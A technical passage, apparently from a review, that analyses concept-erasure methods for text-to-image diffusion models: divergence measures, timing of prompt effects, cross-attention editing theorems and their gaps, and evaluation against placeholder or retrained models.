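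They then compared these distances with human ratings of sentence similarity on seven datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.65 for the whole trajectory, 0.53 for only the first step and 0.57 for only the last. Comparing the finished outputs gave the lowest correlation, 0.51, but that comparison used pairs generated from the same seed, which can differ even when the distributions match. Their sampler added no noise between steps, so the distance is not a true KL divergence and doesn't bound how much the pictures can differ.

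### A toy case

Early in generation, a model can produce almost the same latents for two prompts that it distinguishes clearly. Suppose the finished latent is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of +2 for the concept word and −2 for the placeholder. If $a^2$ is the surviving signal share ($\bar\alpha_t$ in the earlier notation), a noisy latent has a mean of $+2a$ or $-2a$ and a variance of $a^2+(1-a^2)=1$. The means are $4a$ apart, so the divergence is $(4a)^2/2=8a^2$.

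| Signal share $a^2$ | Distance between means | KL divergence | Accuracy of the best possible classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 58% |
| 10% | 1.26 | 0.8 | 74% |
| 50% | 2.83 | 4 | 92% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 8 | 98% |

At a signal share of 1 percent, noise hides so much of the difference that even the best classifier would barely beat chance at identifying the prompt. A tester who looked only at early latents might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the word.

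By contrast, the squared difference between an ideal network's two noise predictions rises and then falls. It equals $16a^2(1-a^2)$, which is 0.16 at a signal share of 1 percent, 4 at 50 percent and 0 at the end. When the latent is almost pure noise, the best prediction is close to the latent itself, whatever the prompt. When the latent is almost clean, it already shows nearly everything the prompt could add. A test that compares the predictions at only one step can therefore miss a word that has a large effect at other steps.

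### How much information a word carries

A related measure starts from an existing picture. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, use the fact that the errors of the best possible denoiser determine how probable a picture is. Let $\lambda=\ln\big(\bar\alpha/(1-\bar\alpha)\big)$ be the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and $x_\lambda$ the picture $x$ with noise added to that level. For a prompt $y$,

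$$-\ln p(x\mid y)=\tfrac12\int\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,y)\big\|^2\,d\lambda+\text{constant}$$

A picture that is easier to denoise with the prompt than without it is more probable given the prompt. Subtracting the same expression without the prompt gives their standard estimator:

$$i^{s}(x;y)=\tfrac12\int\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda)\big\|^2-\big\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,y)\big\|^2\Big]d\lambda$$

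Averaged over pictures and their captions, this is the mutual information between the two, or how much knowing one tells you about the other. The other estimator compares the predictions directly:

$$i^{o}(x;y)=\tfrac12\int\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big\|\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda)-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,y)\big\|^2\,d\lambda$$

For an ideal denoiser, removing the prompt increases the squared error, on average, by the squared difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. This is because the error without the prompt is the error with the prompt plus the difference between the two predictions. Squaring this sum gives a cross term, which averages to zero. Otherwise, the error with the prompt would be partly predictable, and correcting for it would improve the denoiser, which is impossible if it is ideal.

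For a single word $w$ with the rest of the prompt $c$ as context, both predictions include $c$ and only one includes $w$:

$$i^{o}(x;w\mid c)=\tfrac12\int\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big\|\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,c)-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\{w,c\})\big\|^2\,d\lambda$$

This is a substitution test that deletes the word. As the steps of a standard stochastic sampler become very small, the trajectory divergence becomes the same integral, with $C_w$ and $C_u$ as the two prompts, except that it averages over latents the model generates instead of noisy copies of a given picture.

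The two estimators can give different results for an individual picture. The direct comparison has less random variation and is never negative, while the standard estimator is negative when the word makes the picture less probable. If the model that draws landscapes for "okapi" is given real photographs of okapis, the direct comparison would be positive because the word changes the predictions, but the standard estimator should be negative because the word makes the photographs harder to denoise. The standard estimator could therefore be used to check correctness without an okapi classifier.

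Kong and colleagues tested whether a word's conditional information predicts how much a picture changes when the word is removed from its caption. They took captioned photographs, ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 backwards to find the starting noise for each, and regenerated the pictures with a word missing from the caption. Conditional information predicted the size of the change much better than the word's cross-attention weights did. In one case, deleting "bed" from a caption about a woman in a hospital had no visible effect. The attention map highlighted the bed, but the word's conditional information was low because the rest of the caption already implied a bed. Removing a word with low conditional information reliably made only a small change, though removing one with high conditional information sometimes caused changes all over the picture.

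In another caption, "airplane" added almost nothing because "turboprop" was already there. *DiffusionPID* (Zawar, Dewan and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to separate such cases. It divides the information from two words into a part they share, a part unique to each, and a part that comes only from their combination, as when "baseball" shows which kind of "bat" to draw.

The main weakness of these estimates is that a trained network is not an ideal denoiser. The standard estimator subtracts one error from another, and both may be larger than an ideal denoiser's, so Kong and colleagues can't guarantee that their result is an upper or a lower bound on the true information. They still expect reasonable estimates because the networks they used were trained to denoise. That reasoning doesn't apply to an edited network, because the editing deliberately moved some of its predictions away from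 the best ones. For such a network, the integral of squared differences still measures how much the predictions differ between two prompts, but it no longer measures information.

### Distances at a single step

Other methods use cheaper measures. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, define three distances between noise predictions, all at the noisiest step, $T$:

$$\begin{aligned}d_0(i,j)&=\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_T,C_i)-\epsilon_\theta(x_T,C_j)\big\|^2\\ d_1(i,j)&=\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_T,C_i)-\epsilon_\theta(x_T,C_j)\big\|^2\\ d_2(i,j)&=\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_T,C_i)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_T,C_j^{*})\big\|^2\end{aligned}$$

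The distance $d_0$ compares two prompts in the original model, and $d_1$ compares the edited model with the original. The distance $d_2$ compares two inputs to the edited model, an ordinary prompt and $C_j^{*}$, which is optimised to bring the concept back.

Li and colleagues interpret the prediction at step $T$ as a prototype of the concept. This interpretation has some basis, because when a latent contains almost no signal, the best guess at the finished picture is the average of the pictures for that prompt. But a prompt that produces okapis facing left and right equally often could have nearly the same average as one that produces only blurry brown shapes. In the toy case, even an ideal network's predictions differed little at this step. A small distance at step $T$ is therefore weak evidence that a model treats two prompts alike.

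A large $d_1$ between the two models' predictions for the same concept is hard to interpret too, because an edit that ruined the model would also change its response to the concept. Li and colleagues argue that successful erasure guarantees such a change. Let $\Delta$ be the squared distance at step $T$ between the original model's predictions for the concept and for the erasure target. They state that if the erasure loss is at most $\delta<\Delta$, the prediction for the concept must move by at least $(\sqrt\Delta-\sqrt\delta)^2$. This bound holds if the loss at step $T$ is at most $\delta$, but their loss is an average over steps. An edit that matched the target perfectly at the other 999 steps and left step $T$ alone would have an average loss of $\Delta/1000$ without moving the prediction at step $T$.

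*Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) instead estimates how strongly an unwanted concept is present in the latent at each sampling step. The exact score depends on the distribution of finished images that could follow from a given latent, which generally can't be calculated. The method approximates it with normal distributions whose shared variance depends on the noise schedule and an adjustable constant. The score is useful for steering a sampler, but because it is approximate, a value of zero wouldn't prove that the concept is absent.

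### When the prompt has its effect

If most of a word's influence came at particular steps, a tester could focus on those steps. Yi and colleagues tested this by removing the prompt from the last part of generation and scoring how well the pictures still matched their captions. The table gives the average CLIPScore over 30,000 captions.

| Model and sampler | Prompt in all steps | Removed from last 40% | Removed from last 60% | Removed from last 80% |
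|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM | 31.0 | 30.9 | 30.5 | 28.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DPM-Solver | 31.0 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 26.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, DDIM | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.1 | 29.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, DPM-Solver | 31.3 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| PixArt-alpha, DDIM | 28.2 | 25.7 | 19.6 | 15.0 |
| PixArt-alpha, DPM-Solver | 30.7 | 30.7 | 29.4 | 20.6 |

With Stable Diffusion, the first 40 percent of the steps account for nearly everything the score measures. Yi and colleagues also did the reverse. When they withheld the prompt during the early steps and supplied it later, it lost much of its influence. Their explanation is that guidance pushes the latent towards fitting the prompt, and the push weakens once the overall shape fits.

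They conclude that prompts work mainly in the early steps, but PixArt-alpha is a partial exception. With DDIM, it lost almost two thirds of the gap between its full score and its score with hardly any prompt when the prompt was removed from the last 60 percent of steps. With DPM-Solver it lost much less, so the timing depends on the sampler as well as the network. An average CLIPScore is too coarse to show when a model settles a fine distinction, such as whether a striped animal is an okapi or a zebra.

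Switching prompts partway through denoising gives more specific evidence. In *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues (2023) began with "Two balls on the street" and later replaced "balls" with "mugs", which produced mugs in the same layout as the balls. When they changed the word again for the last steps, the mugs took on the texture associated with the new word. The researchers inferred that early steps set the layout, middle steps the shapes of objects, and late steps the fine detail. Their inference rests on a small number of example images, and they switched only the value vectors in cross-attention, keeping the original keys.

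In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) turned this into a systematic test. They started with a neutral prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched at some step to "a realistic photo of an old person", and asked a vision-language model whether the finished picture showed the added concept. Repeating this for every step and many seeds showed how late the concept can be added and still appear. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and context on five models.

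Weather, season, time of day, colour and broad styles such as "sketch" had to be introduced early. Age and gender could be introduced around the middle, and accessories often even later. In Stable Diffusion XL, accessories still appeared in half of the pictures when the switch came with about 41 percent of the denoising process left. Concepts generally became fixed earlier and more abruptly in the two flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, than in the other three.

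The setting also affected how early the animal's word had to enter the prompt. In a living room scene, "horse" had to enter at an earlier denoising step than "cat", presumably because a half-formed living room is easier to complete with a cat. By the same logic, "okapi" might need to enter earlier for a living room scene than for a forest scene.

A late switch from the neutral prompt to the concept can fail even if the word still affects the model's predictions at those steps, because the latent may have gone too far towards another picture for the word to change it. Sammani and colleagues also tried switching from the concept to the neutral prompt, which is a closer test of when an erasure could still work, but they found those results less stable and harder to interpret.

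### Critical windows

Theory suggests why different features settle at different times. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, study the narrow time intervals in which a feature of a diffusion model's picture becomes fixed. If we add noise to pictures of brown cats for a time $t$ and then run an ideal denoiser, the results depend on $t$. When $t$ is small, they are still brown cats. When $t$ is larger, they are cats of any colour, and when it is very large, they could be pictures of anything.

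The middle range begins when noise has made brown cats indistinguishable from cats in general and ends when cats begin to overlap with everything else. Li and Chen prove that the results throughout this range are close to the general distribution of cats, assuming perfect predictions and data made up of well-behaved clusters. Generation reverses the order, so the model determines that the image shows a cat before it determines that the cat is brown.

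The times depend on how far apart the clusters are, with large differences showing up earlier than small ones. In the toy case, two concepts with means a distance $g$ apart have a divergence of $g^2a^2/2$. This reaches 4 at a signal share of 50 percent when $g=4$, but at only 0.5 percent when $g=40$.

The step at which the latents separate depends on the placeholder. The latents for "okapi" and "object" should separate early because the two words usually lead to very different pictures. Replacing "okapi" with "giraffe" should delay the separation, since the animals share a body plan and often a setting. A claim about when a concept appears therefore needs to include the placeholder used for comparison.

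### Editing only the late steps

Carter argues that early steps set the broad layout of an image, while later ones determine details such as the identity of an object or a style. *TRACE* aims to steer generation away from the concept only in the later steps, because changing the early ones could damage other concepts that begin from similar layouts.

The timing evidence supports part of this. Patashnik and colleagues could still turn balls into mugs after the layout had formed. But in Sammani and colleagues' tests, broad styles were among the earliest features to settle. A late edit might therefore not remove the look of a painting, even if it could still change the brushwork.

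A bigger problem is that an edit confined to the late steps conflicts with Carter's standard of complete erasure. Carter states in a corollary that an edit affecting only the late predictions leaves all earlier latents unchanged. Carter presents this as a way to preserve the overall structure of images, but it also applies to prompts that contain the concept word. If "okapi" and "object" led to different early latents before the edit, they still do afterwards. Such an edit can meet the standard only if the original model already treated the two words alike in those steps.

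The finished pictures might still match, because the late steps could cancel the difference. Suppose an edit to the toy model takes effect at a signal share of 50 percent and works perfectly from there on, so the finished distributions are identical. When the edit begins, the divergence is still 4, and the best classifier could identify the prompt from the latent 92 percent of the time.

The full *TRACE* method first changes the cross-attention layers, which act at every step, so it could weaken the early response as well as the late one. But Carter found that this change worked better at less than full strength. The fine-tuning that follows trains the model toward a trajectory that begins with a few ordinary steps of the original model, so it tends to preserve some of the early response. Carter's tests score finished pictures, so they don't show how much of the difference survives in the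 early latents.

The placeholder also affects how much of a concept remains after a late edit. If an edit takes effect at a signal share of 1 percent, the divergence is 0.08 for concepts with means 4 apart, but 8 for concepts with means 40 apart. An editor who wants to make "okapi" indistinguishable from "giraffe" might be able to wait a little. To make it indistinguishable from "object", the editor would have to change the response almost from the first step, where Carter expects the most damage to other concepts.

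## Making a word behave like its placeholder inside the network

If knowing a word means only that the word changes the model's pictures, an editor can try to train that change away. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), Kumari, Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to respond to "Grumpy Cat", a cat made famous online by its sour expression, as it responds to "cat". Carter later tried to get the same effect by editing the cross-attention matrices directly, and offered a proof that the match would be exact.

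### Training a word towards its placeholder

In the notation used here, Kumari and colleagues look for the edited weights $\theta'$ that minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(x_0,\dots,x_T\mid r_u)\,\big\|\,P_{\theta'}(x_0,\dots,x_T\mid r_w)\big)$$

where $r_u$ is a prompt about a cat and $r_w$ the same prompt about Grumpy Cat. They had ChatGPT write 200 cat prompts, generated 1,000 images from them, and then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. Training adds noise to the cat images and pushes the network towards making the same prediction for both versions of the prompt:

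$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma_t\,\big\|\mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,C_u)\big]-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,C_w)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The weight $\gamma_t$ depends on the step, and "sg" means that the update treats the first prediction as fixed.

The divergence uses the original network's prediction for "cat", but this loss uses the edited network's own. Kumari and colleagues made the switch to avoid storing and sampling from a second large network. This changes the aim, because the loss is now zero whenever the edited network responds identically to the two prompts (the one-model condition), even if its response to "cat" has changed. They therefore add the ordinary denoising loss on cat images with cat prompts. They need this partly because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so training on one affects the other.

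The method takes about five minutes per concept. Kumari and colleagues tried it on four characters and four painters' styles, and found that it suppressed them with little damage to related concepts. But their measurements don't show how closely the edited model's "Grumpy Cat" images match the original model's "cat" images, which is the method's objective. They compared the edited model's "Grumpy Cat" images with the original model's images for the same prompts and counted a larger distance as better, so a model that returned grey squares would do well. To test the objective, they would need to compare the edited model's images with the original model's images for "cat" and count a smaller distance as better.

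This order of the divergence requires training on noisy cat images, so the network is rarely trained on latents that already look like Grumpy Cat. When Kumari and colleagues trained on noisy images of the target instead, the results were slightly worse for characters and slightly better for styles. That version could also remove some famous Van Gogh paintings that the standard version did not.

A later retest suggests that the match is often only approximate. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used a vision-language model to judge the images. The method's average forgetting score was 97 percent for four characters and celebrities and 86 percent for three styles, but only 61 percent for four everyday objects (apple, banana, golf ball and cat). Some of the objects that still appeared may not be failures, since a word that perfectly matched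 a placeholder such as "fruit" would still sometimes produce apples.

George and colleagues describe the placeholder as a manually chosen target distribution, and propose a different target. They keep the model's own distribution for each prompt and reduce the probability of images that show the concept:

$$p^*(x\mid r)\;\propto\;p_\theta(x\mid r)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

Here $E(x)$ scores how strongly an image shows the concept, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier invented example, the model's "okapi" pictures were 80 percent okapis, 15 percent horse-like animals and 5 percent other things. If the penalty removes every okapi, the other two groups grow to 75 and 25 percent. Its "animal" pictures were 1, 19 and 80 percent in the same three groups, so the total variation distance is 0.56. By Carter's definition the model still knows the word "okapi", even though it never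 draws an okapi in response to it.

### Carter's theorem

Training only brings the two distributions closer together, but Carter states a theorem that gives a condition under which they would be equal. The condition involves the key and value matrices, the only parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5's image generator that take the encoded prompt as input. According to the theorem, if each of these matrices gives the same output for the vector of $w$ as for the vector of $u$ after an edit, then the edited model prompted with $w$ has the same output distribution as the original model prompted with $u$.

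The proof compares two runs of the edited model, one on each prompt, from the same starting noise. Before the first cross-attention layer, the network has processed only the latent, so the two runs are identical. At that layer, the queries match because they come from the latent, and the keys and values match by assumption, so the outputs match too. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the two noise predictions are equal and the sampler computes the same next latent. This repeats at every sampling step, so the finished pictures are identical.

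This shows that the pictures agree seed by seed, which is more than the definition requires. But both runs took place in the edited model, so the argument doesn't prove the theorem's conclusion that either word now gives what $u$ gave in the original model. For that, the edit must also preserve the original response to $u$ and to the rest of the prompt.

Write $c_i(r)$ for the encoder's vector at position $i$ of prompt $r$. A condition that would be enough is

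$$W'_K\,c_i(r_w)=W_K\,c_i(r_u),\qquad W'_V\,c_i(r_w)=W_V\,c_i(r_u)$$

at every position and in every cross-attention layer. Guidance adds one more requirement. The sampler also uses a prediction for the empty prompt, so the edit must leave the response to that prompt alone as well.

### What the edits do to the placeholder

Carter gives two formulas for the edit. With $d=w-u$, they amount to

$$W'=W-\frac{W d\,d^\top}{\|d\|^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad W'=W-\frac{W d\,w^\top}{\|w\|^2}$$

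The formula on the left removes the direction that separates the two vectors, so both give the same output. The formula on the right maps $w$ to the output $u$ had before the edit. To see their other effects, let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that unedited vectors stay where they are, and take $w=(1,0)$, $u=(0.6,0.8)$ and an unrelated word at $(0.8,0.6)$.

| Edit | $w$ goes to | $u$ goes to | Unrelated word goes to |
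|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Collapsing | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.88, 0.44) |
| Redirecting | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.36, 1.28) | (0.48, 1.24) |

After the collapsing edit, both words give (0.8, 0.4), halfway between their old positions. This satisfies the theorem's assumption (the one-model condition) but not its conclusion (the two-model condition), which requires $w$ to be at (0.6, 0.8). The redirecting edit meets only the two-model condition. It moves $w$ to $u$'s old position but also moves $u$ somewhere else, so the two words still differ inside the edited model.

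The redirecting edit shifts any other vector $v$ by

$$W'v-Wv=-\frac{v\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,W d$$

which is the shift of $w$ itself, scaled by how much $v$ overlaps with $w$. The unrelated word has an overlap of 0.8, so it moves 80 percent as far. The start token matters most here, because it is in every prompt and receives most of the attention. If its vector overlaps with "okapi" even slightly, the edit disturbs every picture the model makes.

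The edited models in Carter's experiments probably didn't satisfy the theorem's assumption, because Carter found that the edit worked better at less than full strength. At half strength, the redirecting edit leaves $w$ at (0.8, 0.4) and moves $u$ to (0.48, 1.04). The later fine-tuning could bring the two responses closer, but the theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning.

### Holding the placeholder still

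The placeholder problem has a fairly simple repair. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, list the vectors that an edit must not move and restrict the edit to directions that don't affect them. Let $w_\perp$ be what is left of $w$ after subtracting its projection onto the space those vectors span. With $u$ as the replacement, their edit is

$$W'=W+\frac{W(u-w)\,w_\perp^\top}{\|w_\perp\|^2}$$

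Protecting $u$ in the example gives $w_\perp=(0.64,-0.48)$. The edit then sends $w$ to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves $u$ at (0.6, 0.8), as the theorem requires. But the unrelated word still moves, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.66, 0.88). Protecting it too is impossible here, because the two protected vectors would span the whole plane and leave $w_\perp=0$.

The text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 have 768 entries, which leaves far more room to protect other words. But protecting a word close to the erased one requires a larger change to the matrix. Suppose "okapi" is erased, "giraffe" is the only protected word, and their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.95. Then $w_\perp$ is only 0.31 times as long as $w$, and the change to the matrix has to be 3.2 times as large as in the redirecting edit. This larger change could shift unprotected words further.

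Unified Concept Editing, an older approach, minimises the total squared error over the erased and preserved words, so it doesn't protect any word exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can disturb preserved words that overlap with the erased one. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the editor uses it to send $w$ to $u$ while preserving both $u$ and the unrelated word. With equal weights, it moves $w$ 93 percent of the way to $u$ and moves the unrelated word about a fifth as far as it moves $w$. An edit can therefore minimise the total error and still match neither of Carter's conditions.

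### The word's meaning spreads through the prompt

Even a perfect edit for the vectors of $w$ and $u$ leaves differences in the rest of the prompt. Carter's proof assumes the prompts differ at only one position, which is true of the typed words but not of the encoded prompts. CLIP's encoder works from left to right, so swapping "okapi" for "object" also changes the vector of every later token.

Those later vectors strongly influence the image. Yi and colleagues took pairs of prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", encoded both and swapped their end-of-text vectors. They give the number of pairs as 1,000 in their introduction but 3,000 in their experimental section. The images tended to follow the prompt that supplied the end-of-text vectors. Their average CLIPScore was 27.6 with that prompt and 23.6 with the one that supplied the words, and two other measures showed the same pattern.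 The effect was strongest for overall shape. Colours and textures sometimes still came from the prompt that supplied the words, so a bird could have the chair's brown colour.

In a second experiment, Yi and colleagues blanked out part of an ordinary encoded prompt by setting its vectors to zero.

| What remains of the encoded prompt | CLIPScore with the full prompt |
|---|---|
| Words and end-of-text vectors | 31.1 |
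| End-of-text vectors only | 30.0 |
| Words only | 24.1 |

Removing every word vector lowered the score by about one point. If an edit neutralized only the vector for "okapi", the model would probably still draw okapis.

Real edits are less limited than that, because the edited matrices also process the end-of-text vectors. If those vectors overlap with $w$, the redirecting edit shifts them too, which may remove some of the information about the okapi. That could be why such edits work in practice. But the size of the shift depends on the overlap, so the edit isn't guaranteed to move the end-of-text vectors to where they would have been for "object".

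Yi and colleagues suggest that the end-of-text tokens dominate because they come after all the words and, in a short prompt, greatly outnumber them. When the researchers repeated the words to leave fewer end-of-text tokens, the images matched the words more closely. The balance therefore depends on prompt length, so an edit that seems complete on long descriptions could fail on a short prompt such as "an okapi".

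They also tested the keys and values separately. When they swapped the end-of-text vectors only in computing the keys, the images still matched the prompt that supplied the words, with a CLIPScore of 31.3 for that prompt and 18.8 for the one that supplied the end-of-text vectors. When they swapped them only in computing the values, the scores were 25.4 and 26.3. The keys affect only how much attention each token gets, and the start token gets most of it regardless. Someone editing the model to change what a word produces can therefore expect most of the effect to come from the value matrices.

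### Substituting before encoding

The placeholder has to go into the prompt before the encoder runs. Encoding "a photo of an okapi" and then replacing the okapi vector with the vector for "object" leaves information about the okapi in the end-of-text vectors. Carter's suggestion of using an end-of-text vector as an "empty" placeholder has a related problem if the vector comes from "a photo of an okapi", because it may carry more information about the okapi than the word's own vector does. An end-of-text vector from an empty prompt avoids this, since it is the same every time and contains nothing about the okapi.

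If the swap happens before encoding, the condition for an exact match must hold at the word's position and every later one. The vectors at those positions also change with the rest of the prompt, so an editor would need one fixed matrix that turns the end-of-text vectors for "an okapi on a beach" into those for "an object on a beach", and does the same for every other setting.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) target this part of the prompt in *TRCE*. They write many pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, then use the least-squares formula to map one prompt's end-of-text vector to the other's. They use only the first end-of-text token because the rest carry similar information. They don't edit the concept word's own vector because they argue that remapping it tends to damage other knowledge. This method is closer to what an exact match requires, but it is still a best fit to a list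 of prompts, so a new setting can produce a vector that the edit handles badly.

### Newer encoders and generators

How far a word's meaning spreads through the encoded prompt depends on the model. *Padding Tone* (2025) tests this in six text-to-image models by replacing either the prompt's tokens or its padding with "clean" padding encoded without the prompt. It uses 500 prompts with ten images each. In Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, whose developers left the text encoder unchanged while training the image generator, the encoded padding carried almost none of the prompt's meaning. Images made without it were almost indistinguishable from the normal ones. In two models whose developers trained the encoder along with the generator, the padding carried the prompt's meaning.

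This doesn't contradict Yi and colleagues, because *Padding Tone* treats CLIP's end-of-text token as a special case, separate from ordinary padding, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 pads with copies of that token. But it means an editor can't assume that information about the okapi is in the same place in every model. Some encoders also spread it to earlier tokens. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 include the encoder from the language model T5, in which every token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. In "an okapi in a forest", the vector for "an" may therefore depend on "okapi" too.

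A bigger difference for Carter's proof arises after encoding. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator reads the text vectors but never changes them. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, text and image tokens take part in the same attention layers and update each other at every step, so padding that starts out empty can pick up information about the picture and pass it on. *Padding Tone* reports that images generated with FLUX without the padding often lacked important details.

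In these models, giving $w$ and $u$ equal keys and values is no longer enough to make them behave alike. The text tokens also supply queries, and each layer adds its output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. A difference between "okapi" and "object" can therefore persist through a layer where their keys and values match, then affect the next layer's queries. These models also feed a summary of the whole prompt into the network outside the attention layers. Zhang and colleagues report good results from applying their edit to FLUX, so closed-form edits can still suppress concepts in such models, but Carter's argument doesn't explain why they would or guarantee an exact match.

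### What an exact match would leave behind

An edit can trivially meet every condition for one word if the software replaces "okapi" with "object" before encoding. A prompt containing "okapi" and the same prompt with "object" then lead to identical latents and internal states at every step. Under Carter's definition, the system no longer knows the word "okapi", and it even meets the standard for complete erasure. Yet the network's weights are unchanged, and the prompt "a brown forest relative of the giraffe with striped legs" still produces an okapi.

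A theorem about one word can't rule this out. Kumari and colleagues found two examples of the problem in practice. Fine-tuning only the text embedding removed "Grumpy Cat" about as well as other methods did, but a slightly misspelled name could still produce the cat. Fine-tuning the key and value matrices was more robust to misspellings. And after they had removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his famous picture. They could remove that prompt too, but only after noticing it.

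Many programs also let users start from a partly noised photograph instead of pure noise. If the photograph shows an okapi, a model that responds to "okapi" exactly as the original model responded to "animal" may still produce a picture of an okapi, because the original would have done so with the same latent and the prompt "animal".

### What the experiments measured

The theorem's gaps matter more because Carter did not show by experiment that the edited model matches the placeholder. The results in *TRACE*, a single-author preprint, look good by the usual standards of the field. Its object score is 85.6 percent, and it reports removing artistic styles in 95 percent of cases. For the names of erased celebrities, 58 percent of the images still contained a face.

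The object score of 85.6 percent is a harmonic mean of several measures of success, not the percentage of images from which the object disappeared. For example, the harmonic mean of two measures, one for removal and one for preservation, would be about 85.6 percent if either were 95 percent and the other 78 percent.

Whether a face rate of 58 percent indicates good erasure depends on the placeholder. If the placeholder is "a person", the original model presumably draws a face most of the time, and an edited model that matched it should do the same. A rate of 58 percent could then mean that the edit had damaged the model's ability to draw people. If the placeholder is "object", 58 percent would be suspiciously high.

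Carter never compared the edited model's images for the erased word with the original model's images for the placeholder, which is the test that would settle whether the two match. The evaluation uses object detectors, face matching, the Fréchet Inception distance and a small human study instead. The comparison would have been easy, since both models were available and a few hundred images from each would have revealed any large mismatch. The results are therefore evidence that the method suppresses concepts, but not that it makes a word equivalent to its placeholder.

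### Comparing with a model that never learned the concept

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, did run a distributional test, though with a different reference. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a set of pictures in 50 artistic styles, then used four existing methods to remove Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. For comparison, they trained further models on the same set without those three styles. Their measure adds the KL divergences in both directions:

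$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{retrained}}\|p_{\text{edited}})+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{edited}}\|p_{\text{retrained}})$$

They estimate it from the two models' denoising errors. A separate classifier reports how often the images no longer show the style.

| Model compared with the retrained one | Monet: style not recognised | Monet: distance | Van Gogh: style not recognised | Van Gogh: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
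| Unedited model | 0% | 84.4 | 0% | 108.2 |
| Another retrained model | 100% | 0.27 | 99% | 1.92 |
| EDiff | 99% | 334.7 | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 180.9 | 100% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 74% | 214.6 | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 77% | 171.6 | 88% | 149.2 |

EDiff and ESD score almost perfectly on the classifier, but the distance measure puts every edited model further from the retrained model than the unedited one was. The size of these distances is somewhat uncertain, because the estimate assumes that the usual approximation to an image's likelihood is off by a similar amount in both models, and an edit that distorts the denoising errors could break that assumption. The retrained models also seem to have started from the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training data probably already included plenty of Van Gogh, so they may have lacked only this dataset's version of the style.

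These distances don't show that the edited models failed to match their placeholders, either, because they may be large partly because some of the methods succeeded. When asked for a Van Gogh, the retrained models consistently produced a wrong style across training runs, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. EDiff and ESD aim for neutral output instead, and they produced pictures with hardly any style. Cho and colleagues point out that this makes the edit easy to detect. Someone who tried a long list of painters could pick out the erased one, because it would be the only name that gave no style.

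## Testing for a concept whose word no longer has an effect

Once a concept's word has lost its effect, researchers learn nothing more by swapping it again, even if the model can still draw the concept. They have to look for the concept in other ways, using tests called probes. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ran several kinds of probe on the same edited models, and the results often disagreed.

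### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues call an edit guidance-based avoidance if it steers generation away from a concept the model could still draw, and destruction-based removal if it makes the model unlikely to draw the concept at all. In the published abstract, they describe removal as reducing the concept's "unconditional likelihood", its probability without a prompt.

Bayes' rule shows how the two differ. Let $T$ be the set of okapi pictures and $y$ any input to the model. Then

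$$\frac{p(T\mid y)}{1-p(T\mid y)}=\frac{p(y\mid T)}{p(y\mid \text{not }T)}\times\frac{p(T)}{1-p(T)}$$

The last fraction is the odds of an okapi with no prompt, and the fraction before it measures how strongly the input points to okapis. Suppose the odds with no prompt are 1 to 100,000 and the word "okapi" multiplies them by 400,000. The odds become 4 to 1, so 80 percent of the pictures show an okapi. An avoidance edit might cut the word's factor to 1 but miss a description of the animal, which could keep its own factor of 400,000 and still produce okapis 80 percent of the time. After a removal edit that divided the odds of an okapi by a million, either the word or the description would produce an okapi in about four pictures per million.

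A substitution test compares the odds under $w$ with the odds under $u$, which cancels the last fraction. So even a perfect result gives no information about whether the concept has become improbable in itself.

This formula may not hold for a real network after an edit, because the predictions with and without a prompt are separate outputs, and an edit can change one without the other. Even if the unconditional probability of an okapi is low, an unusual input could still point to okapis strongly enough to outweigh it. Lu and colleagues' ideal is stricter, since a model that had truly lost the concept would not generate it under any circumstances.

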